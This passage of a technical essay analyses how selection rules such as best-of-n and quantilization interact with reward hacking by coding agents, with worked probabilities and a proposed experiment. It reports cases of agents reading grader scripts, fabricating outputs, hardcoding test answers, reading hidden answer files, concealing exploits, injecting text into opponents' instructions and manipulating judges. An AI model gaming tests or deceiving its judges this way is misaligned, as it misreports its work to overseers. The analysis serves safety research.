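Selecting at every step multiplies the increases in probability, which is a problem when an exploit needs several unusual actions and the judge rates each of them highly. Suppose an exploit needs five particular actions in a row, each with a base chance of 1%. Best-of-4 at each step raises each chance to 3.9%, which makes the whole sequence about 950 times as likely. Best-of-200 among whole runs could make it at most 200 times as likely. However, a judge of single steps has to rate the early actions highly before they have produced the result, while a judge of whole runs only has to rate the result highly.

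The run in Bhandari and colleagues' study where the judge led the agent to the reference solution had this pattern. The judge began leading it there by favouring an action that only tried to reach the benchmark's repository, on the grounds that the task's source code probably defined the expected answer.

Their totals do not suggest that judges usually behave this way. If the judges had always preferred exploits that take a single action, best-of-4 should have roughly doubled the baseline gaming rate of 0.9% and best-of-8 roughly quadrupled it, even allowing for the shorter runs. The rate was 1.0% with best-of-4 and 0.4% with best-of-8, though the comparison is rough because so few runs were gamed.

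### Small errors over many steps

The same multiplication that weakens the bound makes selection at each step powerful. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares selecting once with selecting at every step for text that a model writes piece by piece. Suppose a good answer needs the right choice at each of 50 steps, and the model makes the right choice half the time. Only one complete answer in 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) is good. With a perfect judge of unfinished answers, the model needs about two attempts per step, or 100 in total.

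Real judges make mistakes that can build up. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and the aim is to sample evenly from the strings without a c. The judge rules out c correctly but slightly overrates any string that has just gained an a. If it overrates these strings by 10%, each letter is an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 50 letters this bias is hard to notice, because the count of a's varies by more than that by chance. After 1,000 letters the expected count is about 24 too high, which is one and a half times the usual random variation.

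In another example, a judge's scores arrive one step late. They measure only how good the previous action was, so using them to select among the current proposals achieves nothing. Judging a terminal command before it runs can pose a similar problem, since the command's effects may show only in its output.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the model backtrack. Their algorithm moves at random through the tree of unfinished answers, sometimes adding a piece and sometimes erasing the last one, with probabilities that depend on the judge and the base model. They prove that this stops a broad class of errors from building up as the answer gets longer. Text is easy to erase, but an agent's last command can be hard to undo, which is also a practical difficulty for tree search.

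### Limiting how often an agent reaches each state

For a useful limit on long tasks, a designer can apply it to something other than single actions or complete histories. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, worked out such a rule for finite Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action.

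Kosoy starts from a trusted reference policy, meaning a rule for how to act in every state. Over time this policy spends a certain share of its time in each state, with later steps counting for less. The hidden harm is an unknown penalty for being in a state. It is never negative, and it adds up over time. The "quantilal" policy is the one that maximizes

expected reward − η × R

where R is the largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's share of time in a state to the reference policy's share. The constant η is the most hidden harm that the reference policy might cause on average. The formula has the same form as Carey's guarantee for a single choice, the expected score minus k/q, with R in place of 1/q.

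If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in states where tests are missing, and R is 4, the agent spends at most 4% of its time in those states. This limit holds however many steps the agent takes to reach them, so it covers the write-access example, where limiting each action separately failed.

Kosoy showed that the best policy does not need to remember the past but, unlike an ordinary optimal policy, may have to choose actions at random. A follow-up post, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows how to calculate this policy by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The constraints make these shares consistent with how actions lead from state to state, and rule out any state that the reference policy never visits. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

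The method is hard to apply to language-model agents because the problem is so large. It needs a list of all states, the probability of moving from each state to another, and the share of time the reference policy spends in each. For a coding agent, a state would include every file in the project and everything in the model's context.

The choice of states also matters for safety. If the state in the stock-trading example contains only the share price, no penalty on states can represent the harm from the secret message. Adding the other computer's file to the state solves this, because the reference policy almost never produces the harmful file. But it also creates about 2^1,000,000 states.

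### Choosing among sources of reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) adapted quantilization to a setting where the agent sees the true reward in most states, but the reward it sees in a few "corrupt" states can be wrong. They assume a limit on the number of corrupt states instead of access to a trusted policy.

Their simplest agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a fraction x of all states is corrupt, choosing δ = 1 − √x guarantees a long-run average true reward of at least

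(1 − √x)²

With 0.1% of states corrupt, that is about 0.94, the product of the reward threshold and the chance of avoiding a corrupt state. The result requires that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common, meaning that at most half the states have a true reward below 0.5, at most a tenth below 0.1, and so on. The guarantee also does not cover what happens during exploration, which would be unacceptable if visiting a bad state once could do lasting damage.

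Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one state. An obvious extension is to sample at random from the policies with high observed reward. Everitt and colleagues explain that this can fail if many routes lead to one corrupt state, because hundreds of high-scoring policies may then all get their reward from that state. Similarly, a coding agent could produce a hundred different runs that all pass by editing the same test file.

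Their general agent therefore groups policies by the source of the reward. It assigns each chosen policy a separate set of states that supply its reward. It then picks one of these states at random and follows the policy it was assigned to. A policy that depends on one suspicious state therefore has a smaller chance of being selected than one with many separate sources of reward.

This version requires every fixed policy to settle into a long-run pattern of visits that doesn't depend on where it started. Its guarantee can be very weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one state. Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use because it must first evaluate every possible fixed policy.

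They tested quantilization in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. The quantilizing agent with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.77 with four goal tiles and 0.50 with two, close to what a random choice among the high-reward tiles should give. With one goal tile, it averaged only 0.05, although an even choice between it and the corrupt tile should give 0.45, so the agent evidently did not follow the theoretical rule. Lower thresholds did better with one goal tile, reaching 0.38 at δ = 0.2.

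### What each approach needs in practice

Selecting among whole runs has the tighter bound, but it needs attempts that the harness can repeat and discard. It also judges actions only after the agent has taken them, so, as Zou and colleagues point out, the judge cannot guide the agent during the run. Mistakes can therefore persist. In an example from *Mid-Harness*, installing the wrong package changes the environment for every later command.

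Selecting at each step can stop such an action, if the judge recognizes it. Take the earlier agent with a 0.1% chance of a bad action at each of 50 steps, and suppose that the judge always rejects the bad action instead of preferring it:

| Rule | Judge always prefers the bad action | Judge always rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5% | 5% |
| Best-of-4 at each step | 18% | 1 in 20 billion |
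| Best-of-4 whole runs | 18% | 1 in 176,000 |

The last row gives the chance that the harness returns a run with the bad action. There is an 18% chance that at least one of the four runs takes that action, regardless of which run the judge selects, and the action's side effects remain even if the harness discards the run.

The judge's quality therefore matters more when it works step by step. *Mid-Harness* tested this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that solved 50% of a set of terminal tasks in one run. With eight proposals per step and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the rate rose to 68%. With the agent's own model as judge, it was only 51%. Training that model on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons of pairs of actions raised the rate to 57%. Two thirds of the clear mistakes that remained were about what a command would do or whether it could run at all, which a judge of finished runs can look up.

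A harness can also combine the approaches by running the agent several times with selection at each step and then choosing among the results. The density-ratio limits then multiply too. In *Mid-Harness*, combining selection at each step with one fresh run, guided by a summary of the first run, outperformed choosing among seven ordinary runs at less than half the estimated cost.

Selecting only at some steps keeps the limit far lower. Zou and colleagues' harness samples alternatives only when the first proposal scores badly, so its limit in the earlier calculation was 1.07 per step. If that held throughout a 50-step run, the limit for the whole run would be about 30, compared with 3⁵⁰ for best-of-3 at every step.

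## When each candidate is already the product of optimization

The limits in the previous sections compare what a rule selects with what the agent would have submitted anyway, so they don't measure how hard the agent searched for a high score before submitting. A coding agent may run the tests 30 times during one attempt. If the harness then accepts that attempt without comparing it with any other, n is 1 and every density ratio is 1, even though the tests have already shaped the result.

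### The search inside one attempt

In-context optimization is a search for a high score that a model carries out inside a single candidate. On the bug-fixing task it usually goes like this:

1. The agent reads the bug report and looks for the tests that will judge its work.
2. It drafts a change and runs the tests.
3. It reads the failures and reasons about what would make them go away.
4. It revises the change and runs the tests again, until they pass or its budget runs out.
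5. It submits the final version, which is all that the harness scores.

The third step can lead to a better repair or to a way around the tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize an article whose file was empty. The model opened the script that would check its work, found that it looked only at the format of the answers, and made up a summary. MIRI reproduces notes by an OpenAI model in training whose program kept timing out. The model reasoned that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned, so it planned to report success immediately when the input was empty.

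Agents often state such reasoning explicitly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on chains of linked tasks, 72% of the gaming episodes included a written rationale, according to MIRI. An agent can also use feedback to study the grader. METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

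As a simple model of this search, suppose that each draft for the hard bug has a 1% chance of tampering with the tests, and that no honest draft passes. An agent that submits its first draft tampers 1% of the time. One that keeps drafting until the tests pass, for up to 35 drafts, tampers about 30% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.30), so the search makes tampering about 30 times as likely even without outer selection. If the harness then takes the best of 16 such attempts, it is in effect choosing among up to 560 drafts, but the limit it can calculate from n is still only 16.

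The same search makes agents useful. If each draft also has a 5% chance of being an honest repair that passes, up to 35 drafts raise the chance of an honest repair from 5% to 74%, and the chance of tampering from 1% to 15%. Real drafts are not independent, however. An agent may start tampering with the tests only after several honest ideas have failed, or it may learn from the failures where the real bug is. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how the gaming rate changes during an attempt.

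### Early experiments with revision

In 2024 several groups showed that gaming can arise during a conversation, without further training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model play both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and the author revised it in response. The researchers ran five rounds of revision on 23 essays written by people, and hired 23 annotators to score the results by the judge's criteria.

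With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The same model scored the essays close to the human scores when it judged each one without the earlier conversation. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. This suggests that the shared conversation had changed the judge's standards, and that the essays would not fool GPT-3.5 in general. A harness that scores finished attempts with a fresh judge should avoid this inflation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores also rose for later essays.

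Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by another team, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets became more toxic, and the engagement score did not measure toxicity.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) let models reflect on the feedback from one try and then try again. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini all gamed tasks this way, without any training on tasks that reward gaming. Training a model on the high-scoring outputs from reflection sometimes taught it to overwrite its own reward function. Training on outputs collected the standard way, with the same token budget, never did. The experiments were small, as *Honesty to Subterfuge* acknowledges, but they show how training can later make the results of a search within an attempt part of the base distribution.

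### Reasoning, feedback and memory

Later studies varied the amount of in-context optimization more directly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models across their eight settings. The Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reasoning budget of 2,480 tokens at low effort and 16,000 at high effort. All six models gamed more often on average at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three.

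The averages combine opposite effects, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models also gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. A longer reasoning budget doesn't always increase gaming, because a model can use the extra time to find an exploit or to reject one.

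Feedback has a clearer but modest effect. Zhong and colleagues compared a single submission with repeated submissions, where the agent learned which tests had failed. On average across their models, feedback raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary multi-file projects and from 33% to 38% on the altered projects, where every pass is a shortcut. Hiding the tests entirely almost eliminated successful shortcuts but also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognized the tests' inputs.

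Memory can matter more than either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The answer was in a hidden file that the model could find, and reading it counted as gaming. They ran each of three models 20 times. A model often played several games before it first read the file, but once it had, it almost always did so again. Some of this persistence may arise because some runs were more prone to gaming from the start. But a model that has noted where the answer is also doesn't have to search for it in the next game.

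Experiments with longer searches are harder to interpret because they usually combine revision with selection. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features but not a second, hidden set of tests that used the same features together. Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. Further search steps did not close this gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

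An earlier version of that work, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured how the gap grew. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of each piece alone, while the real goal was to train a complete model faster. At step 10, 26.4% of tasks showed a gain in the visible score but not in training speed. By step 100, 57.8% did. Some of these gains were probably real speedups, since speeding up a small part of a program may hardly affect the whole.

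Asking the agents to review their own progress for gaming did not reliably help. When every improvement in the visible score triggered a review, the rate of such false gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Two further results suggest that longer work does not always mean more gaming. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gaming rose with the number of linked steps in a task, but most of the increase came at the fifth step, where agents could no longer check their own results. The increase therefore depended on the kind of step as well as the number. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote their own harness, and the versions to keep were chosen by grade. Later versions gamed less on graphics tasks outside the set used for grading, although the study does not identify which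 changes were responsible.

### Selection at gaming rates of 1% and 30%

Suppose now that the scorer always ranks gaming first. To give the harness something worth choosing, suppose also that 20% of candidates repair the bug but fail one badly written test, and that the remaining candidates score lower still. The table compares a gaming rate of 1% with the 30% that the agent reached by redrafting:

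| Rule | Gamed, 1% base rate | Honest repair, 1% base rate | Gamed, 30% base rate | Honest repair, 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Best-of-4 | 3.9% | 57% | 76% | 18% |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 83% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Random pick from best 4 of 16 | 4% | 71% | 91% | 9% |

At a 1% rate, picking at random from the best 4 of 16 instead of taking the top one removes almost three quarters of the gaming and lowers honest repair by only 12 points. It also returns more honest repairs than best-of-4, with about the same amount of gaming.

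When 30% of candidates are gamed, picking at random from the top four of 16 removes only about a tenth of the gaming that best-of-16 produces. A batch contains 4.8 gamed candidates on average, and they usually fill all four top places. The rule's density-ratio limit of four guarantees nothing about the gaming rate here, because four times 30% is more than 100%. Submitting the first attempt would produce less gaming and a higher number of honest repairs. To guarantee a gaming rate below 50%, the harness would need a limit under 1.7, and a quantilizer with that limit could discard only about the worst 40% of the base distribution.

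The best number of samples also falls. At a 30% gaming rate, the chance of an honest repair peaks at 24% with n = 2. If more than 40% of candidates gamed, even a second sample would lower that chance. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern immediate decline, one of four ways true reward can respond to stronger selection.

### When the scorer recognizes gaming

The results reverse if the scorer always ranks gamed candidates below the others. Best-of-4 then returns a gamed candidate only if all four are gamed, which cuts a 30% rate to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Gentler selection discards useful information from such a scorer. Picking at random from the best two of four, for example, raises the rate to 4.6%, because the second-best candidate may be gamed even when the best is not.

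Real scorers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of gamed candidates and ranks them last, but the rest fool it so completely that it ranks them first. With a base rate of 30%, the chance of returning a gamed candidate is:

| What the scorer does with gaming | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Random pick from best 4 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks it first | 76% | 99.7% | 91% |
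| Recognizes 90% of it, ranks the rest first | 12% | 39% | 12% |
| Ranks it last | 0.8% | 1 in 232 million | 1 in 109,000 |

With the judge in the middle row, a small amount of selection is very useful. Best-of-3 does best, at 11%, because three candidates usually include one that the judge rightly prefers. With 16 candidates, the 3% that fool the judge turn up often enough that best-of-16 does worse than no selection. Picking at random from the best four of the 16 helps considerably.

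The useful quantity is therefore the share of all candidates that are both gamed and ranked above the honest ones. Here that share is 3%, so selection has much the same effect as it did at the 1% base rate, even though 30% of the candidates are gamed. A developer who knows only the overall gaming rate cannot tell whether to select more strongly or more weakly.

The scorer can also rank a dishonest candidate above an honest one. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. At one point it produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up each test program in a 2,900-line table of stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because of its visible score.

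Deliberate exploits like this were rare in their experiments. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, which passed that feature's tests but failed when features had to work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. If most candidates have this fault, the harness may find no sound program in the ranking, and a random pick from the top few will probably have the fault too.

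### When candidates share an exploit

The calculations so far treat candidates as independent draws with the same chance of gaming. But if the average rate is 30% because all candidates game on the same 30% of tasks and none game on the rest, every selection rule will pick a gaming candidate on 30% of tasks. This could happen when some projects contain an obvious exploit that any sufficiently persistent agent will find.

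Candidates can also share an exploit because one attempt passes it on to the next. Suppose a harness gives each new attempt the notes from earlier ones. Each attempt has a 5% chance of discovering an exploit, all later attempts then use it, and the scorer ranks gaming first. The table compares this harness with one that keeps its 16 attempts separate:

| Rule | Separate attempts | Attempts that share notes |
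|---|---|---|
| One of the 16 at random | 5% | 34% |
| Best-of-16 | 56% | 56% |
| Random pick from best 4 of 16 | 20% | 52% |

Sharing notes makes no difference to best-of-16, because one discovered exploit is enough for it to pick a gamed candidate either way. But sharing notes removes nearly all of the protection that gentler selection gives, because a batch with one gamed candidate now usually contains several. The usual limit on the chance that gentler selection picks a gamed candidate, four times the 5% base rate, does not cover attempts that share notes. Roth and colleagues found that their models rarely gave up an exploit they remembered, so this worry is not just theoretical.

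### Extremal and adversarial Goodhart

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, distinguishes several ways that optimizing a measure can make it unreliable. Two of them explain why the same selection rule works well in some of these cases and badly in others.

In *extremal Goodhart*, the score is a good guide to quality for typical candidates, but this relation fails for extreme ones, even though nothing has designed them to exploit the score. A developer can reduce the problem by staying closer to typical candidates, and Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization as a way to do this.

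In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent deliberately manipulates the score. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any search through a rich enough set of possibilities will include some that do this. The search may also find solutions that are themselves optimizers, which adds a second point where the goal can be wrong. A coding agent's attempt fits this description even if the agent aims only to pass the tests, because it has already searched for whatever makes them pass.

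A quantilizer can multiply the average error of the trusted distribution by up to 1/q. Suppose a gamed candidate's score is too high by 1 and all other scores are right, so that the average error equals the gaming rate. If 1% of candidates are gamed, a developer who accepts an average error of 0.1 can choose q = 0.1. If 30% are gamed, no value of q meets that standard, because even q = 1 leaves an error of 0.3. In-context optimization can cause this increase in error before the quantilizer selects a candidate.

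Optimizing each candidate can also change how the scorer ranks gamed solutions. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of gamed candidates, and the agent can consult it before submitting. If each rewrite of a gamed solution has an independent 10% chance of fooling the judge, 65% of gamed solutions will fool it within ten rewrites. The share of all candidates that are gamed and fool the judge rises from 3% to about 20%. Best-of-16 then returns a gamed solution 97% of the time instead of 39%, and a random pick from the best four does so 71% of the time instead of 12%. The share of candidates that are gamed is still 30%, so a developer who measured only that rate would not notice the change.

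It is less clear whether current agents would write for a judge in this way. The closest evidence in Roth and colleagues' tests comes from two-player games in which a model could secretly add text to its opponent's instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31% of runs, but seven of the twelve models never did. These figures could understate the problem, because writing a misleading report may be easier for an agent than tampering with an opponent's instructions, or overstate it, because the researchers set up the opportunity.

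Adversarial gaming is also harder to detect in small tests. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a manipulative system has reason to behave well until testing ends, and that manipulation from within a search may appear only when the search is powerful enough. A pilot study in which agents revise their work twice could therefore give a reassuring result that does not hold when they revise it 30 times.

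### Testing inner and outer optimization separately

Of the published experiments, Bhandari and colleagues' seems closest to a direct test of whether stronger selection increases gaming by agents. Gaming was about equally rare with and without selection at each step. Most flagged attempts exploited the task's environment. In three, for example, the agent made a program exit early to skip the code that crashed.

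With only 17 flagged attempts, selection could have done anything from cutting the gaming rate to a quarter to slightly more than doubling it, even assuming the attempts were independent. Repeated runs on the same 89 tasks make the uncertainty larger. The selector rated each action's likely progress and could not see the final test score, so the experiment provides little evidence about selection by tests passed. All the agents could revise their work as they went, so the experiment did not vary the strength of the inner search.

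Zhao and colleagues provide another partial comparison, between two of their search procedures that improve a single program step by step. One returns the last version, and the other returns the version with the highest visible score. With Codex, keeping the highest scorer produced the largest gap between visible and hidden tests. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points whichever procedure they used, as one would expect if most of the gap arose within the steps. OpenCode, a third agent, did better with either of these procedures than with a tree search. These differences between agents make any general rule about outer selection doubtful.

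A better experiment would vary the two kinds of optimization separately. It could use solvable bugs, each with visible tests for the agent and hidden tests for the researchers, and proceed as follows:

1. Limit each attempt to 2, 8 or 32 test runs.
2. Make 16 separate attempts at each bug under each limit, and store them all.
3. Apply several selection rules to the same stored attempts, such as no selection, best-of-16 and a random pick from the best four.
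4. Repeat the selection with a judge that the agents could not consult.
5. Make a new set of attempts in which the agents can consult the judge, and select among those too.

About 110 bugs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing gaming rates of 15% and 4%, the rates for best-of-16 and the gentler rule at a 1% base rate. The first three steps would then take 5,280 attempts. The design can also compare the best of 16 attempts with 2 test runs each against a single attempt with 32, which uses the same number of test runs.

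The formulas for independent candidates give the expected gaming rate of each rule, based on the base rate and the scorer's ranking. If best-of-16 selected gamed attempts much less often than expected, it would probably be because gaming clusters on certain bugs. If the gentler rule lost its advantage as the number of test runs rose, the inner search would be the main problem. For the first three steps, reviewers would need to read only the four highest-scoring attempts and one random attempt from each batch, at most 1,650 in all.
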